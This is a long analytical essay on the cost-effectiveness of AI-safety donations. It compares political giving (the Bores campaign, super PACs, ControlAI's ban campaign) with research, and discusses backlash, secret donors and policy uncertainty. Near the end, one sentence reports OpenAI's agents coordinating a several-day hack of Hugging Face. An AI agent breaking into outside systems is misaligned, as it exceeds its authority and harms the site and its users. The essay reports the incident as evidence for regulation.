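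The cost of a win also rose during the campaign. In April 2026, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* estimated that $3,500 raised his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or just under $35 million per expected win. Neyman now thought a very close result was more likely, but it was too late for gifts to attract endorsements, and because so much outside money had arrived, he expected $3,500 to bring in five votes instead of twelve. If a win is worth two basis points, the cost is about $17.5 million per basis point. He also thought a win had become more valuable, partly because House Democrats would treat Bores as a leader on AI, but he gave no new number. A win would have had to be worth about eight basis points to match the launch-day cost per basis point.

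### A ban on superintelligence

ControlAI's estimate of a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year is mostly gut feeling, and it doesn't include how much risk a ban would remove. If the campaign takes three years, it would cost $150 million. The cost of each unit of risk reduction then depends on how high the risk is without a ban and how much of it a ban would permanently remove.

People disagree enormously about the risk. In the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the LessWrong version of ControlAI's plan, one participant thought it "extremely overdetermined" that everyone dies without a ban, while another put the risk at 1% to 5%.

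How long the ban lasts matters just as much. A ban that collapses after ten years lowers total risk only if people have used the time to make the technology safer. ControlAI agrees that a ban would need constant upkeep, which the $150 million doesn't cover.

| Risk without a ban | Share the ban removes for good | Expected reduction at a 10% chance | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 1,000 basis points | $150,000 |
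| 10% | All | 100 | $1.5 million |
| 10% | Half | 50 | $3 million |
| 10% | A tenth | 10 | $15 million |
| 1% | A tenth | 1 | $150 million |

The $3 million row is the fairest comparison with Bores because it is based on a ban being worth 500 basis points, the same as Neyman's whole gap between wise and unwise American government. But it also depends on ControlAI's 10% chance of success. If the odds of clearing each of ControlAI's six barriers were even, that chance would fall to 1.6% and the price would rise to $19 million.

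### Research

Most published figures that look like prices for research are actually the most somebody would pay. The best known come from *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a discussion Linch Zhang started on the Effective Altruism Forum. Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million for work that reliably removed a basis point of risk, and would go to about $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned against funding the work, but would still pay for research and early steps.

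These numbers are old and rested on little evidence even when they were new. Zhang worked backward from one project, which he declined to name, that people had come to see as worth funding. In 2022 he added that he saw more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them, and that he worried people would base large decisions on them. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* collected several such limits and found a median equivalent to about $460 million per basis point.

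Zhang's $100 million is the most a funder would pay, while Bores's $4.25 million is an estimated cost, so the gap between them doesn't show that politics is 24 times as good as research. Society's limit is far higher than Zhang's. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, starts from the $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. Cutting the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is then worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the whole United States. Every option here costs far less than that per basis point, so Jones's limit can't help a donor choose between them.

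To estimate the actual cost of research, one has to assume how much it lowers risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, which a college freshman posted in 2026, assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5% of its current level. The range that inspired this was 5% to 10%, from a forum comment, and the author found no empirical basis for it. The post was meant to value careers, but it also gives a price:

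- If the risk is 10%, a 5% cut is worth 50 basis points.
- The post puts the field's total effort at roughly 15,000 researcher-years, so one more year is about a ten-thousandth of a doubling, or 0.005 basis points.
- At $200,000 a year, a basis point costs about $40 million. If a doubling cuts the risk by 10% instead, it costs about $20 million.

The post also shows how much one wrong input can change an estimate. It attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose estimate was 25%. That error raised the price from $16 million to more than $500 million per basis point. The author has since posted a correction and warned that other inputs are probably wrong too.

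An older post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, estimates the effect of careers. A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 of them make a basis point. In the post's model with diminishing returns, adding one career to a field of 350 people averts 49 microdooms. With the roughly 1,100 people counted in 2025, the same formula gives about 16.

Neyman's guess for the cost of creating a career, plus ten years of work at $200,000 a year, comes to between $2.5 million and $3 million, or $16 million to $19 million per basis point. In the model, an ideal workforce could lower risk by 20 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%. Halving the assumed reduction to 10 points doubles the cost to about $35 million per basis point.

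### When the ranking changes

The prices below are for a donor who thinks existential risk from AI is 10% and that good policy could remove half of it. They apply only if nobody else would have supplied the money, which seems least likely for research.

| Option | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| ControlAI's campaign, three years | $3 million |
| Bores, launch day | $4.25 million |
| Bores, April 2026 | $17.5 million |
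| Friendly super PAC for Bores, a quarter as effective as early gifts | $21 million |
| Average research | $20 million to $40 million |

The contribution limit makes large donations much less cost-effective on this scale. The donor with $100,000 would have had to send all but $7,000 of it through a super PAC, and would have paid an average of about $16 million per basis point, which is hardly better than research.

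For the cheaper options, the ranking depends on inputs that could easily be wrong by a factor of three or ten:

| Change to one estimate | New price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban is 3.3% | $9 million | Bores on launch day beats ControlAI |
| Chance of a ban is 1% | $30 million | ControlAI is level with research |
| Bores's effect is a third as large | $13 million | Bores still beats research |
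| Bores's effect is a tenth as large | $43 million | Research beats Bores |
| Votes cost three times as much and Bores's effect is a third as large | $38 million | Bores is level with research |
| A research project is ten times as good as average | $4 million | Research is level with Bores |

A threefold error is enough to reorder the political options, but average research would still rank behind the cheapest of them. A tenfold error, or two threefold errors in the same direction, would eliminate politics' lead. Two such errors would be unsurprising in a chain of four or five guesses.

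The last row is also plausible. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* includes a model in which a tenth of the people have 90% of the impact. The top tenth are then nine times as productive as the average, and everyone else is a ninth as productive as the average. If average research costs $40 million per basis point, the best costs about $4.4 million and the rest about $360 million. If a donor can tell them apart, which research they fund matters more than whether they fund research or politics.

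The overall level of risk, which people argue about most, has little effect on the ranking. If the donor lowers her estimate from 10% to 1% and scales everything else to match, every price rises tenfold and the order stays the same. But if she takes the price of a ban from someone who expects extinction and the price of research from someone who doesn't, the mismatch in their risk estimates can by itself create a hundredfold difference between the two prices.

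### Stein-Perlman's fivefold estimate

In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, Zach Stein-Perlman estimated that some gifts to politicians and PACs are five times as good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. His estimate doesn't account for risk. In the same comment, he invited people who wanted to give at least $20,000 to message him privately.

Stein-Perlman named two 501(c)(4)s he felt good about, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, but did not say whether they were the best ones he had in mind. He also did not name the candidates or PACs, or explain what he was measuring. He later posted about how political gifts can harm careers and about donation taxes, but none of his post titles through the end of 2025 suggests a model behind the estimate.

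It isn't clear whether Stein-Perlman's estimate included Bores, who announced his campaign 19 days later. Neyman thought donating to Bores was two to three times as good as the next-best political donation. By that ratio, if Stein-Perlman was thinking of Bores, the next-best political donations were only about twice as good as donating to the best lobbying groups. If he was thinking of the next-best donations, donating to Bores was 10 to 15 times as good as donating to those groups.

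Neyman called most of the other political opportunities too sensitive to discuss. That secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of promising candidates would also help Leading the Future. Neyman later formed a working group to rank political donations, according to Kaufman's *Coming around to political donations*. People who wanted recommendations filled out a form that asked for a phone number and a professional reference. But donors who can't see the reasoning have to trust the adviser. Neyman's and Stein-Perlman's opinions also aren't independent, since Neyman thanked Stein-Perlman for comments on the Bores post.

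Kaufman offers a plausible explanation for why donations to candidates might be a bargain. Most charitable money legally can't go to candidates, and billionaires face the same contribution limits as everyone else, so the richest donors can't use up the best opportunities. This argument applies to direct gifts to campaigns but not to super PACs, which can take unlimited sums, and Stein-Perlman's estimate covered PACs too.

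The estimate also conflicts with ControlAI's. If an early gift to Bores cost $4.25 million per basis point and was five times as good as the best 501(c)(4), then the best 501(c)(4) costs about $21 million per basis point. ControlAI is a 501(c)(4), and its estimate is $3 million. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, unless they rest on different assumptions about how much good a ban would do.

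### Why the cheapest option probably costs more

Even an honest estimate is likely to be too optimistic if a donor picked it because it looked the best. This is the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose ten projects all cost $30 million per basis point, and each estimate is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one estimate will be three times too low. A donor who picks the project with the lowest estimate will therefore almost always expect to pay $10 million per basis point but actually pay $30 million.

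The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward what is typical for the field, and to move less reliable estimates further. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2011. Suppose a typical option costs $40 million per basis point, and most are within a factor of three of that. Neyman's cost estimate has four uncertain inputs. If each is off by a factor of three, the total is typically off by a factor of nine, since some errors cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate's error is then twice as large as the real variation between options, so its weight should be 1/(1 + 2²), or one-fifth.

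Neyman's launch-day price is about nine times as good as $40 million. With a weight of one-fifth, that advantage shrinks to 9<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.6, barely more than the 1.52 a political gift needs to make up for the lost tax deduction. If real options vary by a factor of nine instead, the weight is one-half and a threefold advantage remains. So the case for politics depends heavily on how much donors believe the options differ.

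This correction assumes that errors are random, but people who need money tend to overestimate what it will achieve. ControlAI published its 10% figure in an appeal for funding. Public First's co-leader Brad Carson called the Bores race "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to Encode. He may be right, but a super PAC's leader is unlikely to call any result a waste of money. Neyman tried to counter this bias by asking readers to email him if they saw large downsides, because he feared that people were readier to share arguments for donating than arguments against.

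All of these prices also leave out the chance that the money makes things worse. One commenter said the most serious omission in the freshman's model was that safety research can do harm by making AI easier to sell. The author suggested a 10% chance that research raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would make a basis point of risk reduction 25% more expensive. A critic of ControlAI's plan argued that warnings about AI had already inspired the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments could start an arms race. If a campaign has a 10% chance of removing 500 basis points and an equal chance of adding 500, its expected benefit is zero no matter how much it spends.

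Finally, several groups can count the same result. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the backlash against Leading the Future had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Public First's allies also spent heavily on that race, and Neyman's readers gave early, but they can't each have supplied all the votes. Suppose a law worth five basis points passes only because three groups all worked on it. Each group can truthfully claim that the law would have failed without its work, so their reports add up to 15 basis points. A donor deciding whether to rescue one of the groups should count all five basis points, but a foundation that added the three reports together would overstate the field's total achievement threefold.

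### Using the numbers anyway

A donor can still use the prices to work out what they would have to believe about a candidate like Bores. If they could otherwise fund average research at $40 million per basis point, then at the launch-day price Bores only has to improve Congress by 0.21%, about one member's equal share, to do as much good per dollar. At the April price, he has to be worth nearly five average members. A former congressional staffer could say something sensible about whether one legislator matters as much as five others, but probably not about whether he lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 5,000.

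The answer changes if the donor knows the research field well enough to reliably find projects in the top tenth, which cost $4.4 million per basis point. The candidate then has to be worth about ten average members, even on launch day.

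## Whether political spending provokes its own opposition

A political donation can leave its cause worse off than no donation. It may prompt opponents to donate an even larger sum, or tie AI safety so closely to one party that the other rejects it. Politicians may decide that the subject causes too much trouble to be worth taking up. Safety groups also need allies with other priorities, who may later refuse a deal that would make a catastrophe less likely.

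Anton Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood* is the fullest argument that AI safety is running all of these risks. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks political money could help the 2028 presidential candidates find a way to talk about AI safety and push a divided Congress to act. But he worries that many employees of AI companies are about to become rich and will find only a few groups in Washington that can use their money.

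### When opponents respond

Leicht thinks that concentrated political spending tends to cancel itself out. The safety network Public First and its industry rival Leading the Future each want to prove they can decide races, so when one endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to stop that candidate. He adds that an attack can succeed with a fraction of the money the other side spends. His example is Alex Bores's primary in New York, where the two networks spent enormous sums and the early favorite won anyway.

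A dollar does net harm only if the opposing money it provokes does more damage than the dollar does good. Early gifts to Bores were fairly safe by that test, because even if opponents had responded four times as strongly as Neyman assumed, they would have canceled only about a third of the benefit.

The margin is much thinner for a gift to a friendly super PAC. If its dollars are as effective as the opponent's, $1 of opposing money cancels $1 of help. If attacks are three times as effective, as Leicht's remark might suggest, 33 cents of opposing money cancels it. So the risk of doing harm applies mainly to large donors who give after both networks have committed to a race.

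The industry's super PAC came first, though. Sledge reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and that Public First appeared months later to counter it. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First's super PACs $500,000, told Transformer that the industry's super PAC "motivated me in particular." This is the clearest case of AI money creating its own opponent, and it supports Leicht's mechanism, but the money was the industry's. The safety side could have stayed out of elections and still faced a well-funded adversary.

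Leicht also says that the fighting has scared politicians away from AI, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand. He names nobody, and events in the months after his essay suggest otherwise. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Cyber incidents had made AI harder to ignore. A candidate in a close primary may still prefer to say nothing about AI, since that could keep both networks out of the race.

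### Many groups or one

Leicht's advice to donors rests on two claims about how political groups use money. One is that a group can't spend large sums well until Washington trusts it. That takes time, because the group has to establish a presence there, hire senior operatives with good reputations and test its messages. A fund that only pools donors' money doesn't solve this problem.

He also expects diminishing returns. Early money helps a group find a way of talking about AI safety that fits a politician's existing views, and gives the politician enough reason to stick with it under industry pressure. Once a presidential candidate and a few lawmakers have adopted the message, most further money goes into winning elections, where he thinks it achieves little.

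Together, these claims favor starting new groups early over adding to the largest ones. The donor's $100,000 would add about an eighth of one percent to the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by June. The same gift would pay one person for six months to start a group for politicians whom nobody in AI safety can reach now. Leicht mentions several kinds: right-wing candidates who distrust donors from the Democratic establishment, moderates who like technology but would accept a narrow rule for the most advanced models, and left-wing populists who want nothing to do with groups tied to AI companies. He wants foundations to look for founders and pay for polling before the new donors arrive, and he wants those donors to say publicly what they would fund.

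The case for a single concentrated effort rests partly on what it takes to pass a law. If Democrats are the party most likely to regulate technology, and no Democrat can succeed without unions, child safety groups and public opinion, then safety groups should join that coalition and commit all their resources to it. A large fund can also make a credible threat. The crypto super PAC Fairshake gained influence partly because politicians believed it could end their careers, and ten small groups with different demands would not have that effect.

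Leicht takes this argument seriously but replies that another dollar buys less than it implies when both sides are already spending heavily. He is probably right, given what happened in New York. His preference for many groups is harder to defend when the goal is a particular bill, because a legislator who hears five incompatible requests from five safety groups has a good excuse to do nothing. He would accept such conflicts because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

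Having many groups may not prevent a backlash. Leicht thinks separate organizations with real disagreements would be hard to attack as one conspiracy, but critics often group organizations by who funds them rather than by what they advocate. Campaign Legal Center labels both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future "Big AI", although they want very different laws. Critics could also lump together ten safety groups funded by the same few hundred Anthropic employees.

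Tailoring the message to each party can also look bad. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another ad promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leicht's groups would at least believe what they told each audience, but voters who learned that the same donors funded both ads might not see the difference.

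### The Great American AI Act

Leicht's main example of a coalition that has limited its own options involves the Great American AI Act, a bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. The 269-page draft they released on June 4, 2026 would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made those rules easier to enforce, and given more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also included parts of other bipartisan bills, including protections for whistleblowers.

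In exchange, the industry would have received *preemption*, meaning federal law would override state laws. States could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper thought this provision could cancel the three existing state laws on developers of the most advanced models.

Trahan had safety reasons for accepting this trade. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan attributed her decision to the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. A safety advocate might have seen her as the kind of legislator the movement needs.

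Instead, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the field's leading advocacy groups, ran two ads against Trahan in her district. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-leads Public First. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes a six-figure campaign. One ad showed civil rights marches of the 1960s, followed by the claim that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll those rights back and that Trahan was siding with them. The other played "Amazing Grace" over grim headlines and, by Leicht's account, ended on a candlelight vigil for dead children. Neither ad discussed whether the draft would make advanced AI safer.

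ARI gave its own reasons in MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, where Carson said that the industry and the Trump administration would love a Democrat to front their plan to freeze state laws. He added that Congress had many ways to pass AI safeguards without removing state protections for children, civil rights and privacy. After the draft came out, he argued in MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. States have often acted on technology while Congress stalled, so this objection was serious even for someone who cared only about catastrophic risk.

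ARI announced the ads on a Monday, and the sponsors released the draft that Thursday. Criticizing the ads for ignoring the draft's merits is therefore a little unfair, but ARI had also committed itself to a public fight before the draft was released.

ARI's allies help to explain why. Its partners against preemption included Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and local chapters of Indivisible. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published the coalition's May 21 letter to Trahan, in which the groups say they have spent a year fighting preemption. Leicht argues that this alliance is excellent at stopping bills but can't easily support one, because a union or a child safety group gains nothing from a deal that gives up state laws in return for rules about catastrophic risk.

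He thinks the opposition is also betting that the terms will keep improving as voters care more about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the June draft would have been worth three units of safety and a later bill without preemption would be worth five. Waiting is then worthwhile if the later bill is at least 60% as likely to pass as the draft was. If there is also a 20% chance that the later law would come too late to help, the bill must be at least 75% as likely to pass. Leicht thought the draft was never going to pass, so waiting would seem to sacrifice little. His main worry was what other politicians would learn from seeing a potential ally attacked.

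The draft had problems besides the ads. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), issued the day the draft was released, rejected it as unequal to "the enormity of the moment". The White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and organized labor.

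Trahan continued to work on the subject. Seven weeks later, she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the rules for advanced AI and narrowed the preemption. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits.

| Version | Effect on state laws | Republican sponsors or supporters |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | No state regulation of AI development for three years | Obernolte and two others |
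| July bill | Narrower preemption, with no end date | The same three |
| Revised bill, by December | Leaves stronger state laws in force | None |

The July bill won over several critics. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. Leicht thought it was worth trying to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of ARI's partners in the campaign, called it a step in the right direction, so belonging to the alliance evidently didn't stop a group from changing its position.

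Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) partly changed its position. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it welcomed the revisions but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the system of private auditors would take years to build. It also objected to letting companies decide whether to release a dangerous model. These safety arguments are much better than the ones in the ads.

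By early December, the preemption was gone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which overrides stronger state laws, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." But none of the three had become law, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said they were still talking.

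ARI has therefore got the better terms it sought, at least on paper. Trahan stayed engaged and ended up closer to ARI's position, the opposite of what Leicht feared. The drawback is the loss of a Republican partner whom the next bill may need. Other causes, including the summer's cyber incidents and the approach of an election that Democrats won, could explain both results, so the six-figure ad campaign shouldn't get much of the credit or blame.

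### The partisanship worry

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the best evidence that safety policy can become associated with one party. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but it also covered discrimination, workers' rights and much else. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the new policy as a sharp departure, aimed at winning a race with China and removing regulations.

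We can't learn much about advocacy from this history. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, so he might have revoked this one even if its supporters had carefully courted Republicans. The history does suggest that a safety rule is more vulnerable if a single president issues it and packages it with causes the other party dislikes.

The partisan label didn't last either. About sixteen months later, Trump signed his own order on AI safety and cybersecurity. By December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force had told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues think that a licensing bill by Democratic senator Adam Schiff would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Frightening new capabilities seem to have changed Republican policy more than any donor did.

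Sixteen months is still a long time if AI is advancing quickly. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has about a 13% chance of arriving during a gap that long. At 30% a year, the chance is nearly 40%. A backlash that fades can therefore still do great harm.

Republican support also appears stronger for states' rights than for federal AI rules. ARI helped organize a letter against the June draft's preemption. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Michael Moore's office, reports signers from 42 states, led by a Democrat from Massachusetts and a Republican from Ohio. That makes ARI's coalition look less left-wing than Leicht suggests. But a Republican can comfortably defend states' rights without supporting any federal rules. Of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy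 of Utah.

Democrats will run Congress from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Money that makes AI safety more popular with Democrats while annoying Republicans could easily reduce the chance of a law in 2027. Public First has tried to avoid this by running a super PAC for each party, but one reader of Transformer's coverage complained that the group had backed Trump-aligned candidates with no real commitment to AI safety over more moderate Republicans, and had antagonized the left by spending in divisive Democratic primaries.

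### Secret donors

Public First's network wants AI companies to be more open, so opponents can easily criticize it for funding its super PACs with anonymous money. Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI group of its kind passing money on to super PACs at the time, and that many of its known donors come from communities that emphasize candor.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. A spokesperson said instead that the group was raising the public's demand for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Transformer responded that this accusation is much less persuasive when voters can't see who funds the group making it.

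Public First Action could truthfully reply that an AI company's secrets are more dangerous than the names of its own donors, but that won't persuade a voter who already suspects that one group of technology millionaires is fighting another. Leading the Future isn't fully open either. The AI company Perplexity, which is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, gave it $100,000 through a technically separate entity. If both sides look evasive, the industry probably loses less, because the safety side depends more on seeming to act in the public interest.

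Nobody has measured whether the secrecy lost Public First any votes or meetings. Donors have a good reason to want secrecy, since a public record can hurt a later career in government. But the donor gets that benefit while the whole movement shares the damage to its reputation. A group could reduce this conflict by using anonymous gifts only for education and lobbying, and paying for election ads with money from donors willing to be named. Six people, including Anthropic's Jan Leike, had already given directly to the super PACs under their own names.

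### Warnings that speed up the race

Advocacy could also backfire in a more disturbing way, by succeeding. The critic of ControlAI's plan blamed warnings about AI for the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, citing early emails from Elon Musk that show he was afraid of AI before he helped found OpenAI. The critic argued that people who hear AI is dangerous decide to build it first because the power it offers is so tempting, and that governments would do the same once they understood its military potential.

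ControlAI answered that the founders did what people in their jobs usually do. Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, started a company, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, did AI research. Democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favor caution if those people understand the risk. ControlAI also tells lawmakers that superintelligence would escape its builders' control and so be useless as a weapon.

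The critic was not persuaded, because by the same logic politicians would seek power, as they usually do. Another participant thought politics had worked reasonably well for limiting nuclear weapons, and someone replied that it had also worked very well for creating them.

Warnings about AI backfired when they led entrepreneurs to found the AI companies, and ControlAI's explanation doesn't change that. The founders could have started other companies, and it took an argument about AI's importance to make them start these. But few powerful people thought about AI at all then. By late 2026, governments had seen its military and cyber uses for themselves, so another briefing adds little to the temptation to pursue it. Many officials may still not have heard why nobody might be able to control the AI that results. The risk of backfiring seems greatest when an advocate leads with how powerful AI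 will be, or with the danger that China will build it first.

### Dickens's reply

Dickens accepts that advocacy can backfire but thinks the field has to take that risk at some point. A movement that waits for a campaign with no possible downside will never run one. When to start is a harder question, and the answer depends on timelines. A group that expects transformative AI within a few years loses much more by waiting than one that expects it to take decades, which has time to test its messages quietly.

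He also relies on research into protests, which suggests that public pressure usually helps. Protests are largest where a cause is already popular, so a simple comparison can't show what the protest itself achieved. To isolate that effect, the economist Andreas Madestam and his colleagues compared places where rain kept people home from the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, with places where it didn't. Where the weather was good, the movement later grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced more than one extra Republican vote.

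The political scientist Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s moved toward the Democrats by about two percentage points. He also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and found that they pushed white voters toward the Republicans, probably by enough to decide that year's presidential election. Whether protests backfire therefore depends on what protesters do, and AI safety groups can choose to remain peaceful.

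Rain falls on whole regions at once, so these studies contain fewer independent comparisons than counties. They also cover large movements on subjects that voters already understood, and they mostly measure votes for a party. A protest by a hundred people outside an AI company's office may be too small to have any of these effects, good or bad.

The research on protests gives donors a decent reason not to fear that funding PauseAI US will set the cause back. It is much less reassuring about a super PAC with secret donors or an attack ad against a sympathetic legislator, because an expensive ad mainly shows that somebody has money and is weaker evidence than a crowd that ordinary people care.

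## Whether advocacy runs ahead of the evidence

People who say that AI safety advocacy is running ahead of the evidence can mean different things. Some think nobody has shown that the risk is large enough to justify new laws. Others accept the risk but doubt that anyone knows which laws would reduce it. Still others object when a campaign misleads lawmakers by claiming more than its own evidence supports. Donors should respond differently to each complaint. Research can help if nobody knows which policy works, but the remedy for a misleading campaign is to fund a more careful one.

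### The size of the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability of extinction can't provide one because nobody can back it up. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one because the same physics applies to both, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

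The remaining evidence is personal judgment. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. They calculate that ordinary scoring would need around a hundred million forecasts to expose this flaw. That overstates the difficulty, because most of those forecasts would be about common events. Suppose she gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that were really one-in-a-million. By her own numbers, there would be only a 5%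 chance that none of them happened, so if none did, that would count heavily against her. The real obstacle is the lack of comparable events, since the 300 might be storms or coups, and a forecaster who is good at those may still know little about AI.

They still want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader is right about their prediction, but their demand for a justification still stands, and a ban is much harder to justify than a rule that companies must report accidents.

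There is also more evidence now than in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that a law on containing AI agents would address a real problem. The case for such a law doesn't depend on the chance of extinction, which nobody can calculate from this incident.

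### Which policies would help

The best-informed doubts about policy come from inside the field. Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its 2020 *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* said that for many policy goals, the organization didn't know whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run, which it called "sign uncertainty". A policy with a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm has only 40% of the expected value it would have if it were certain to help.

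In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people and had found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would lower existential risk. Several people, including him, had tried to settle such questions through research, but it wasn't clear that they had got far. A commenter was surprised by this, having seen hardly any of the usual planning exercises, such as listing plausible goals and testing them against several possible futures.

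Muehlhauser had become more definite by April 2023, when he published a list of policies he tentatively thought would improve the odds. Lizka (2023) reposted the full text as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. Muehlhauser proposed that the government license the development of the most advanced models and the large clusters of chips used to train them. His list also included safety tests with independent auditors, mandatory incident reports, clearer liability for developers, and a way to shut down a large cluster quickly.

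He warned that none of the ideas on the list had received enough scrutiny or was detailed enough to implement, and that any of them might turn out to do harm. He wrote that the post shouldn't convince anyone. The economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of the ideas but objected strongly to security features on chips, which he thought could lead to mass surveillance of computer use.

Expert opinion can reverse quickly. According to a footnote, Muehlhauser had weakly favored subsidies for American chipmaking a year earlier. After newer analysis, he weakly opposed them, partly because they might speed up AI. Anyone who had funded a campaign based on his earlier view would have been promoting a policy he now thought was probably harmful.

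Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) still described substantial uncertainty about how different policies might affect the risks, but it named California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill as examples of valuable proposals. The next year, Muehlhauser helped recruit Caleb Watney as a successor for American policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

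In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney finds it "surprisingly hard to know" which technical limits governments should enforce today, but he is confident about building institutions that would be useful in almost any future. His main example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which he says could do its job properly for about $84 million a year. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, similarly recommends giving governments more capacity and information without putting large barriers in the way of innovation.

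Since 2020, the field's largest funder has become much more confident in rules that give the government information and in bodies that can use it. It is still unsure where the government should set hard limits. Doubts about policy are therefore a weak reason to oppose lobbying for better testing and reporting, but they are a serious objection to many of the field's more ambitious demands.

### Claims that go too far

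A campaign can support a good policy against a real danger and still mislead people. This is most worrying when one funder pays for several of the sources a lawmaker consults. A senator might read a think tank's paper, ask the AI specialist in her office about it and then meet an advocate. If all three agree, she may think she has three independent opinions, even if the same foundation funded all three.

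Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes instead of harms that AI was already causing. Muehlhauser's 2021 post had advertised a similar fellowship and advised readers to build credibility in government and elsewhere so that they could help once it was clearer which policies were good. This approach sounds sensible for an organization that admits it doesn't know which policies are good, but it is easy to see why it unsettled outsiders.

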